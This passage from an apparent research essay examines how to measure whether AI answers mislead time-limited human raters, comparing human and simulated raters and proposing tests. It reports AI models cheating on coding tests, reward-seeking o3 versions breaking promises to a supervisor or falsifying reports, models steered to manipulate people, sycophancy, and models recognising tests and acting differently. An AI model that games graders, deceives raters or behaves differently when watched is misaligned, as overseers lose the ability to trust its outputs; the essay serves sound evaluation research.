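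Wen's reading task paid raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. At those rates, raters who accept 40% of wrong answers earn an average of 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $1.50 = $2.40 for each wrong answer they judge. If they accept 80% of right answers, they earn an average of $2.70 for each right one. The table applies these payments to three differences, the last about as large as the effect in Wen's reading task.

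| False positive rates of the two models | Wrong answers needed per model | Rater-hours for both models | Pay for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 306 | $15,500 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 77 | $3,900 |
| 41% and 65% | 64 | 13 | $630 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the formula squares it. The amounts leave out recruitment, practice rounds and the website's fees. They also assume that verdicts are independent, so the test would need more raters if one model misleads some people much more easily than it misleads others. Programs would cost more to judge. At ten minutes and up to $9 per verdict, the test in the first row would take 1,020 hours and cost up to $55,000.

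Judge models are far cheaper than human raters, though producing the answers costs the same either way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that about 1,000 judge calls per model took minutes and cost almost nothing. The test in the first row needs 6,120 verdicts. If the judge read 5,500 tokens for each, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, the total would be about $34, less than 1/400 of what the raters would earn.

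Still, $15,500 is not much for a company that trains chatbots. The 6,120 verdicts would be at most about 0.6% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The cost becomes a serious obstacle for an academic group that wants to keep a ranking up to date. Testing 13 models, as Thaman did, with 3,060 answers from each would take about 2,000 rater-hours and $100,000, and each new model would add $7,800.

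But existing benchmarks don't aim for that much precision. Prasad and colleagues ran each agent about 180 times, and their margins of error are mostly six or seven points. A test with 180 wrong and 180 right answers per model would have a margin of about seven points on the false positive rate. Each model would take 18 rater-hours and cost about $920, or $12,000 for all 13. Cost therefore explains why nobody runs such a test every week, but not why none exists.

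### Which other obstacles are decisive

Ethics review is probably a minor obstacle for most tasks. University researchers usually need approval for experiments on people, which can take weeks. But raters who check a program or an answer about a story run little risk, and the researchers can tell them beforehand that some of the answers are wrong. Studies of medical advice or emotional pressure would deserve closer scrutiny.

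Slow results are a more practical problem, because rates can change quickly from one model to the next. On one coding benchmark, Luo and colleagues found confirmed cheating in 73% of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in 11% for Fable 5.1. The set-ups and tasks weren't identical, so some of the drop may have other causes. A human study that took six months might describe a model that most people had stopped using. The rating needn't take that long, since 35 people could complete 306 hours of work in about nine hours each. Recruitment and training take longer, but a permanent panel of raters would need them only once.

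Human verdicts are also harder to redo. If researchers decide they should have worded the question differently, they can ask a judge model again within minutes, but human raters have already seen the answers. An error in processing the verdicts is as easy to repair in human data, because the verdicts themselves are sound. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes such an error, in which a program searched each judge's verdict for the word CORRECT and therefore counted every INCORRECT as correct. The researchers noticed because a very small model appeared to have answered everything correctly.

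The choice of raters affects the results too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how more or less capable raters would change their results. Another laboratory with different raters could get a different rate for the same model. This is a good reason not to compare rates from separate studies, but it does little to justify avoiding human raters, because judge models vary as well. When Quan and colleagues had six models look for reward hacking, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of the clean outputs and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2%. They couldn't finish testing another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, because its provider withdrew it. If researchers can store and run a judge model themselves, they can keep using it unchanged, whereas a panel of people gains experience and eventually breaks up. A language model that imitated hurried raters would have the same advantage, if it made the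 same mistakes.

The change in how developers train models may have done more to draw attention away from raters. Wang and colleagues describe human preferences as expensive and noisy, which is one reason to train with AI judges and automatic checks instead. Training a model against unit tests directly rewards exploiting them, so it makes sense for benchmarks to check for this. But training on an automatic reward can still make a model's output harder for people to judge, as it did for Wen's programming model and OpenAI's mathematics model. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting an automatic reward does less harm when people can recognise the bad output and reject it, so raters' ability to do this matters even when the model wasn't trained on their judgements.

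Obtaining gold labels is the one obstacle that more money and better organisation may not remove. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree about this however long they have, and dividing the question into smaller ones helps only if those are easier to judge. Without an agreed answer, nobody can count how often raters accept a wrong one, so raters' errors on research advice, legal strategy or forecasts about the distant future cannot be measured this way.

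ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench all adapt existing collections of coding tasks that come with automatic tests. The convenience of building on these collections probably explains the lack of human raters better than any difficulty with labels does. The benchmarks already produce labelled material that people could judge. Every program that passes an impossible test is a known cheat, and honest solutions to the unaltered tasks could serve as the right answers. Researchers could give programmers ten minutes to judge each program, and count how many of the cheats they accept.

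## Whether a simulated rater can replace a human one

A language model could judge those programs for a tiny fraction of programmers' pay, and developers already use models in similar roles. When they evaluate customer-service agents, they often have one model play the customer and another score the conversation. But a simulated rater that replaces a hurried person has to make mistakes. An accurate judge would reject the wrong answers that people accept, so the model being tested would appear to mislead nobody.

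### Making the same mistakes

Suppose timed raters accept 40 of 100 wrong answers and a simulated rater also accepts 40. The false positive rates match, but the two sets of 40 could be identical or have nothing in common. If the simulated rater's choices were unrelated to people's, about 16 answers would be in both sets. The rates would then match only by coincidence, and they could differ for the next model evaluated.

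A strong model judge can read a 3,750-word passage in seconds and find the line that contradicts a quotation, which a person with three minutes would probably miss. A weak one makes plenty of mistakes, but they may not be the mistakes people make. It may fail on arithmetic that people find easy, for example, and still get right some questions that people get wrong.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared model judges with people under a time limit. They chose a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems and recruited 19 university students to judge them. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with the model's explanation and eight without it. A warning appeared after three minutes, and the verdict became final after four. Three small commercial models judged the same answers, either immediately or after up to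 256 tokens of reasoning.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It also allows a rough estimate of shared mistakes. If the judge and the students each accept about half of the answers, they agree on a share (1 + κ)/2 of them. Agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, so

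share that both get wrong = ½ × [(1 + κ)/2 − 1 + judge's error rate + students' error rate].

For immediate verdicts on explained answers, the judge and the students were both wrong ½ × [0.7505 − 1 + 0.152 + 0.191] ≈ 4.7% of the time. The students were wrong 19.1% of the time, so the judge shared about a quarter of their mistakes.

| What the judge saw and did | Judge's accuracy | Students' accuracy | κ | Students' mistakes that the judge shared | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
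|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 45% | 45% |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 17% | 15% |
| Answer and explanation, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 24% | 15% |
| Answer and explanation, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 7% | 9% |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate on explained answers, but it then shared fewer of the students' mistakes. The weakest judge was wrong almost half of the time, yet its mistakes overlapped with the students' no more than chance would predict. (Its low accuracy was partly by design, because the researchers had picked half of the answers for being ones that such a judge got wrong.)

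Forty answers are too few for precise estimates, and two students wouldn't share all their mistakes either. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models approximate people of similar capability. That reasonably describes the accuracies in the third row, but the overlap is too small to predict which answers would mislead a student.

Averaging over many items can hide such disagreements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of how chatbots behave. The correlation for single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, and it rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot. Agreement was lowest for deference in both cases. This exception is worrying because a deferential answer may be the kind that wins a rater's approval.

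### A simple rule that imitated raters

The best evidence for replacing human raters comes from Wen's programming task, where the stand-in was the two-test rule used as the reward, not a language model. The rule's correlation with human raters was 0.59, almost as high as the raters' correlation with one another (0.63).

The rule must have reproduced some of the raters' mistakes. If it had only true correctness in common with them, its correlation with their verdicts would equal its correlation with correctness multiplied by theirs. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and correctness, and the rule's can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed 0.49. The observed correlation between the rule and the raters' verdicts was higher, at 0.59, although part of the gap may be chance. A correct program passes every test, so the rule can err only by accepting a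 wrong program. The mistakes it shared with raters were therefore false positives, which are what a simulated rater needs to reproduce.

The rule probably did well because it copied the raters' procedure, and a simulated rater for the reading task could do the same. It could receive only the argument, the lines the argument refers to and a few hundred other words from the passage, which is roughly what a person can read in three minutes. OpenAI's small verifier suggests that limiting the judge can help, because solutions written to suit it also became easier for people to check. But a simulated rater built this way would include only the checks its designers noticed. The two-test rule treats a readable program and an unreadable one the same if both pass, so it can't detect any effect of readability on raters.

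### Simulated users compared with real ones

The largest comparisons between models and people concern simulated users, which converse with an AI agent as well as judging it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order and software checks the resulting database. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded with a simulated user. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer with the same agent.

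The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Its average with simulated users was 50%, because the tasks were grouped into six levels of simulated success, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. The two averages differed by less than five points, but the gap within each level averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with one.

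Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers set the levels. They ran each task only five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks at the 0% level therefore had true success rates above 0% for simulated users. This can't explain why the gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), since both groups did the same tasks.

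The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The reasons for failure differed between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent, but only 24.5% of those with real users.

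*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. It combines similarity in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more leniently than people did on how human the agent sounded and on willingness to use it again, but slightly more strictly on whether the task had succeeded. In a small trial, describing real customers' habits in the prompt made some of a simulator's behaviour more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

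A simulated rater needs to judge like a person, and it may do so even if it doesn't chat like one. The default simulator in *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, wrote 37.5 words per message while real users wrote 12.8, yet its judgements of which results were relevant agreed with those of official assessors.

Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, tested judgement more directly by measuring when people rely on an AI's answer. Fifty people saw questions and only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", then chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) put the same 90 questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the results with the published human reliance rates for five subjects and three degrees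 of certainty.

| | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on answer: college maths, "I'm certain it's" | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Relied on answer: law, "I'm certain it's" | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Relied on answer: law, "I'm not sure it's" | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Average error over all 15 rates | – | 22.5 points | 30.9 points |
| Rank correlation with people's rates | – | 0.84 | 0.87 |

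Qwen ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, but it misjudged the rates by 30.9 points on average. A high rank correlation is easy to achieve here because people relied on confident answers far more than on hesitant ones, so a model that responds to the same wording will get most of the order right. Differences between subjects were harder to predict. Mistral Small, the best model in this comparison, misjudged them by 8.3 points on average, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have been wrong by only 4.6. Wang and Hu estimated that two groups of people would differ by 3.5 points.

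Rel-A.I. tested no frontier model, so a stronger one might do better. It also released only averages for each condition, so nobody can check whether the models relied on the same answers as people did.

### Agreement with people and ignorance of success

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found much closer agreement between models and people, in a setting where people's ratings of conversations were almost unrelated to whether the conversations had succeeded. Three people read 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, without knowing which had succeeded. They were instructed to rate how it felt to be served, from 1 to 7.

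If a rating of 5 or higher counts as approval, the panel approved 40 of the 150 conversations. Of those 40, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 86 (57.3%) of all 150. The panel approved 27% of both the failures (23 of 86) and the successes (17 of 64), so there is no sign that approval indicated success. With so few approved conversations, though, the true failure rates of approved and other conversations could differ by as much as 18 points in either direction.

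In one conversation, a customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders, and the agent reported that it had done so, but one order remained unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The panel saw only the messages, not the agent's actions or the database, so even a patient reader could have missed the failure.

Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the panel's satisfaction ratings at 0.846 and 0.827, close to the 0.85 correlation between people. This agreement could make either judge a good simulated rater, whose purpose is to predict what people approve. But both are useless as a source of gold labels for whether a conversation succeeded, because they miss the same failures the panel misses, and checking them against the panel would not reveal those errors.

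The judge can rank conversations in a similar order to people, and so correlate with them, while approving a different number. When Opus 4.8 played an ordinary shopper, it rated 84 conversations 5 or higher, and 50 of them had failed. If these came from the same 150 conversations, as the counts suggest, it approved 58% of the failures while the panel approved 27%. Combining three people's scores makes high ratings rarer, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, researchers would have to set a stricter cut-off for the judge before using it to estimate a false positive rate.

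The panel in *GAUGE* had only three people, and they rated satisfaction rather than correctness. Wen's raters, by contrast, were looking for errors and earned more when they judged correctly. *GAUGE* therefore shows that a model can closely imitate people's impressions, but it does not show that a model can imitate people who are trying to catch a mistake.

The judge's instructions and evidence made a large difference. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues also showed the judge the task and the agent's actions, and told it to put company policy and results first. Only 20.0% of the conversations it then accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. In a separate set of tutoring sessions, a maths tutor said that 11 players who each pass to every other player three times make 165 passes. The correct answer is 11 × 10 × 3 = 330. The human rating was 10 out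 of 10, and a model playing an ordinary user gave 7 out of 7. With the stricter instructions, Opus 4.8 gave 1 out of 7. Researchers could use one model as both the simulated user and the strict judge, but they would have to give it separate instructions and evidence for each role.

### Training against the stand-in

A developer can also use a simulated rater's scores as a training reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on about 130,000 real conversations. Before writing each message, the simulated user privately rates the assistant's last answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained assistants on these ratings, which took less than half the computation needed with a separate judge.

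The trained simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.39 to 0.45 with the reference ratings, which another model had inferred from the conversation logs. The researchers told that model to consider only faults that a user could notice. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but training an assistant on its ratings won't penalize errors that users can't see.

Suppose again that people and a simulated rater each accept 40 of 100 wrong answers, with 25 accepted by both. If such training makes the model give only the kinds of wrong answer that the simulated rater accepts, the simulated rater's false positive rate rises from 40% to 100%. People accept 25 of every 40 such answers, so their rate rises from 40% to 62.5%. If both had accepted only 16 of the same answers, people's rate would have stayed at 40%.

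A more faithful simulated rater is more dangerous as a source of reward, because more of what the model learns from it also works on people. After training, the rate at which the simulated rater is misled also exaggerates the effect on people, so researchers shouldn't measure the result with the same judge that supplied the reward. Switching to another judge helps only partly, because judges can share errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, two model judges shared about two thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places.

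### Combining simulated raters with people

Researchers can use simulated and human raters together. Suppose a simulated rater judges 2,000 wrong answers from one model and accepts 50%. Timed human raters judge a random 200 of these and accept 42%, while the simulated rater accepts 51% of the same 200. The simulated rater is nine points too lenient on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 50 − 9 = 41%. Because people supply the correction, a poor simulated rater makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

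How much human work this saves depends on the correlation between the two sets of verdicts on wrong answers. If the simulated rater judges a very large number of answers and the researchers weight its verdicts optimally, they need

n × (1 − correlation²)

human verdicts for the precision that n would give alone. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 40% and 45% took about 1,530 verdicts on wrong answers per model. With a correlation of 0.59, the number falls to about 1,000, and with 0.85 to about 425. Those correlations come from Wen's programs, some of them right, and from *GAUGE*'s satisfaction ratings. The correlation for wrong answers alone may be lower, and at 0.3 the saving is only 9%.

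Answers on which model judges disagree deserve extra attention from human raters, because *CulturalRiddles* found that people disagreed more often about these answers too. But human raters should also see some answers on which the judges agree, since judges that share their errors can agree and still differ from people. Every answer should therefore have a known chance of going to a human rater, and the researchers should give more weight to verdicts on answers that were less likely to be chosen.

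To rely on the simulated rater with few or no new human verdicts, researchers would need evidence that the correction it needs stays about the same from one model to the next. If it were 9 points too lenient with one model and 20 with another, two equally misleading models would appear to differ by 11 points. In a demanding test based on Wen's reading task, a valid simulated rater would accept about 41% of the wrong answers from before RLHF and about 65% from after it, and these would largely be the ones that people accepted. It would also have to pass with models and raters not used to build it. If people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had ten minutes, a simulated ten-minute rater would have to do the same.

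Human raters will be needed longest for comparing models that differ only slightly. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten points, the main judge in *GAUGE* preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for larger differences. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the ranking holds.

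Zhu's group had model judges assess wrong answers that Tulu, an openly published model, gave to school maths problems before and after a stage of preference training. When the judges saw explanations for wrong answers they had accepted without one, they rejected 71.7% of those from before this stage and 60.2% of those from after it. Wen's study would predict a drop like this, but Zhu's group did not match the wrong answers across the two versions, and their human study did not cover this comparison. Timed human raters could judge a random sample from both versions to test whether people's false positive rate also rises.

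## Separating the model's tendency from the rater's error

Suppose timed raters accept 60% of a model's wrong answers. The questions may be so hard that people would accept almost any answer, or the raters may be careless. The model may also write so fluently about everything that its errors sound as good as its correct answers. Any of these would produce a high false positive rate even if the model's answers did not depend on who would judge them.

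People often accept wrong answers to questions they can't answer themselves. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer 48 questions. None of them said they knew the answers beforehand, and the researchers asked them not to search the web on their own. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer matched it in 9 of them. ChatGPT usually explained its answers, which may have helped persuade participants, but they would probably have caught more of the errors on subjects they knew.

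*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that most existing indicators of propensity only average how often a tendency appears. A false positive rate averages over the raters' weaknesses as well as the model's behaviour. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers need to know what the model would have written if it had expected a different rater.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

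The Google DeepMind study of manipulation, published in March 2026, measured propensity and efficacy separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

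- **Explicit steering:** participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side by using manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

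Afterwards they marked their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

The measure of propensity was the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight cues, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. In the public policy experiments, the only ones where the researchers counted cues, this share was 30.3% with explicit steering and 8.8% without it. One measure of efficacy was how many people changed sides, among those who had started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The published counts give these shares:

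| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, explicit steering made the odds of changing sides 2.10 times those of the control group, compared with 1.83 times without explicit steering. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but raised the share of people who changed sides by only about three percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the extra cues could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. In health, explicit steering clearly changed more minds.

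People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned another group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeds, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

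The cue rates are uncertain because a language model counted the cues. Its labels were 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult. The rates also depended on who the model was talking to. When language models played the participants, the cue rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%.

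That last figure comes closest to measuring the propensity in ordinary use, since both steered groups talked to a model with a covert goal. The study also can't provide a false positive rate, because someone who changes sides on facial recognition has not necessarily accepted an error. But its control group is a useful precedent. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker. Researchers measuring what a model's writing adds therefore need to choose the comparison text carefully.

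### Two copies that expect different graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its judge. Their study, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, concerns reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. (The grader here is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs.) A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers separated the two as follows:

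1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, for each of two imaginary worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how a model behaved, since the copies might simply have imitated that behaviour.
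3. They gave both copies the same task. To finish it, the model needed a restricted editing tool, and to get access to the tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use it.
4. They subtracted one copy's rate of broken promises from the other's.

In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that changed its behaviour might then have been trying to please its users or developers. Giving the leadership the opposite preference removes this ambiguity.

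The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that did not include safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from the other copy, which nearly stopped breaking promises once it believed the grader valued honesty. The early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets made honesty more salient. Comparing the two copies largely cancels out any effect that both sets share. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, where the model could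 falsify a report. However, all of this evidence comes from a single training run.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources than training it in, but Højmark and colleagues gave two reasons for training. The model might not believe an implausible statement in its prompt, and it might recognise the stated conflict as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. When they tried stating the preference in the prompt, the gap did not grow from the early to the late versions and shrank on many comparisons, while the models reasoned more about being evaluated. In one example, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. The test would have counted this reward-seeking as loyalty to users.

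Training the belief into a model seems to avoid most of this. The researchers used language models to scan about 80,000 outputs for signs that a model doubted the documents, then read the most suspicious ones and found one case. But this scan can only find doubts that a model puts into words.

### When a model recognises the test

Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from both sources and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well they can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

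It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering their awareness of tests, but that the size and direction of the change varied between models. Awareness that a model doesn't state may also affect its behaviour more than awareness it does state.

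Suppose a model writes misleading arguments in 10% of its answers when it classifies the situation as a test and in 30% otherwise. If it classifies 90% of a benchmark's questions as tests, the benchmark's measured rate will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. If it classifies only 10% of everyday requests as tests, the everyday rate is 28%. A benchmark can also overstate the everyday rate. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it detects that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

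A comparison between two prompts is also a problem if one looks more like a test. Mentioning a rater with three minutes is a strong hint that the prompt is a test. Researchers could check by having the model classify both sets of prompts as test or real use, and the two sets should get about the same scores. The wording of that question matters, because Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

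### A proposal: restating the same wrong answer

These methods suggest a two-part test with timed raters. It is a proposal, and all the numbers in it are invented.

The first part measures how much of the raters' error comes from the model's presentation. Take the story of the captain who turned back because of low fuel, and a model that blames a storm. Raters would see one of three versions of its answer:

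- **Bare answer:** "The captain turned back because of a storm."
- **Neutral restatement:** every claim and quotation in the model's argument, in plain words, without emphasis, reassurance or repetition.
- **Original:** the argument as the model wrote it.

An editor who doesn't know which answers are wrong would prepare the same three versions of the model's right answers. Suppose there are 100 wrong and 100 right answers, with these results:

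| | Bare answer | Neutral restatement | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Difference | 25 | 27 | 18 |

Raters accepted 60% of the wrong answers (the false positive rate), but they would have accepted 35% without any argument. The model's claims, including any invented quotations, added another 10 percentage points, and its presentation added 15. The presentation increased acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, which made it harder for raters to tell them apart.

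There is some evidence that presentation can have this kind of effect. The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied how long AI explanations were and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer or more certain-sounding explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

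Neutral restatements are hard to get from a language model. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that models often change how certain a text sounds. When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a model turned a possible explanation of a chest X-ray into a definite one.

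Raters would approve a restatement more often if it sounded surer than the original, and the test would then underestimate the effect of the model's own presentation. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced this problem in Belem's study but did not eliminate it. Human editors could write the restatements instead, and other people could compare each one with the original without knowing which text came first. Several people should check each pair, because Belem's annotators agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain.

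### The proposal's second part: writing for a different judge

A restatement can show that the model's presentation misleads raters, but not that the model wrote that way because it expected a rater in a hurry. Models do adjust to their audience. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged whether people who described a personal conflict had been in the wrong. The models were more likely to withhold or soften criticism when they replied to the person directly than when they judged the case independently. Similarly, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings behaved badly mainly towards gullible or dependent users.

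The second part of the test would use contrastive belief training to vary what the model believes about its raters. One copy of the model would learn from documents that people with three minutes grade its answers, while experts with unlimited time only help to write the questions. The other copy would learn from documents with these roles swapped. The documents would describe how long the graders have and what they can see, but would not mention that hurried people miss errors, since that could hint that the model should exploit them.

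Both copies would then answer the same 200 questions with identical prompts. The same group of timed raters would judge the answers from both copies, without knowing which copy wrote them, and no rater would see a question twice. The untimed expert exists only in the model's expectations, apart from the people who establish the gold labels. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Copy that expected a three-minute rater | Copy that expected an untimed expert |
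|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48 (60%) | 28 (40%) |
| Right answers | 120 | 130 |
| Right answers accepted | 96 (80%) | 104 (80%) |

Raters accepted 20 more wrong answers from the copy that expected a hurried rater than from the other copy. They accepted 40% of the other copy's wrong answers. At that rate, they would have accepted 32 of this copy's 80, four more than they accepted from the other copy. So four of the extra 20 come from its additional mistakes, and 16 from a higher acceptance rate. That rate might be higher because its mistakes were on harder questions, so researchers should also compare acceptance rates on questions that both copies got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

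The acceptance rate for right answers matters because good writers also adapt to hurried readers, by being brief and putting the main point first. That should help raters accept right answers as well as wrong ones. Here, raters accepted 80% of the right answers from each copy, so clearer writing is unlikely to explain the result. If that rate had risen from 80% to 95%, the result would be much harder to interpret.

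A finding of no difference would also need checking, because the training might not have worked. When Højmark and colleagues trained one model on two opposing preferences, it correctly recalled one of them only 27% of the time. When trained only on the documents for that preference, the model recalled it every time. Researchers should therefore ask each copy who grades its answers before concluding that its expectations made no difference.

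### Whether the model had the right answer

The ten additional wrong answers might be ordinary mistakes, or the model might have had the right answer and given another. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate these possibilities by asking a model what it believes and comparing this with what it says under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats an answer as a model's default belief if the model gives it consistently over five attempts when it has no incentive to lie.

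In the proposed test, researchers could ask the original model each question five times, with the full passage and no mention of a rater. Suppose the copy that expected a hurried rater gave 80 wrong answers, 24 of them on questions the original model had got right all five times, while the other copy gave 70, with 12 on such questions. On the remaining questions, the copies gave 56 and 58 wrong answers, so the increase is entirely on questions the model seemed able to answer correctly.

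A model can give five right answers without having the information. With only two options, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question would get it right five times in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A model that nearly always gets a question right will also occasionally get it wrong by chance. But chance results like these should be about equally common in both copies, so the difference between 24 and 12 is better evidence than the 24 alone.

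The questions can also influence the answers. *Did you lie?* warns that a prompt containing part of the answer may change the belief researchers are trying to measure, and does not consider any single method sufficient. A model may also have information that it doesn't report when asked. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes detecting this by testing whether a model's choices still help predict the truth after accounting for its stated probabilities. If they do, the model in some sense knows more than it says. On the reading task, a model might claim to be unsure why the captain turned back, yet quote every passage about the weather while avoiding the line about fuel.

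### Habits that do not depend on the judge

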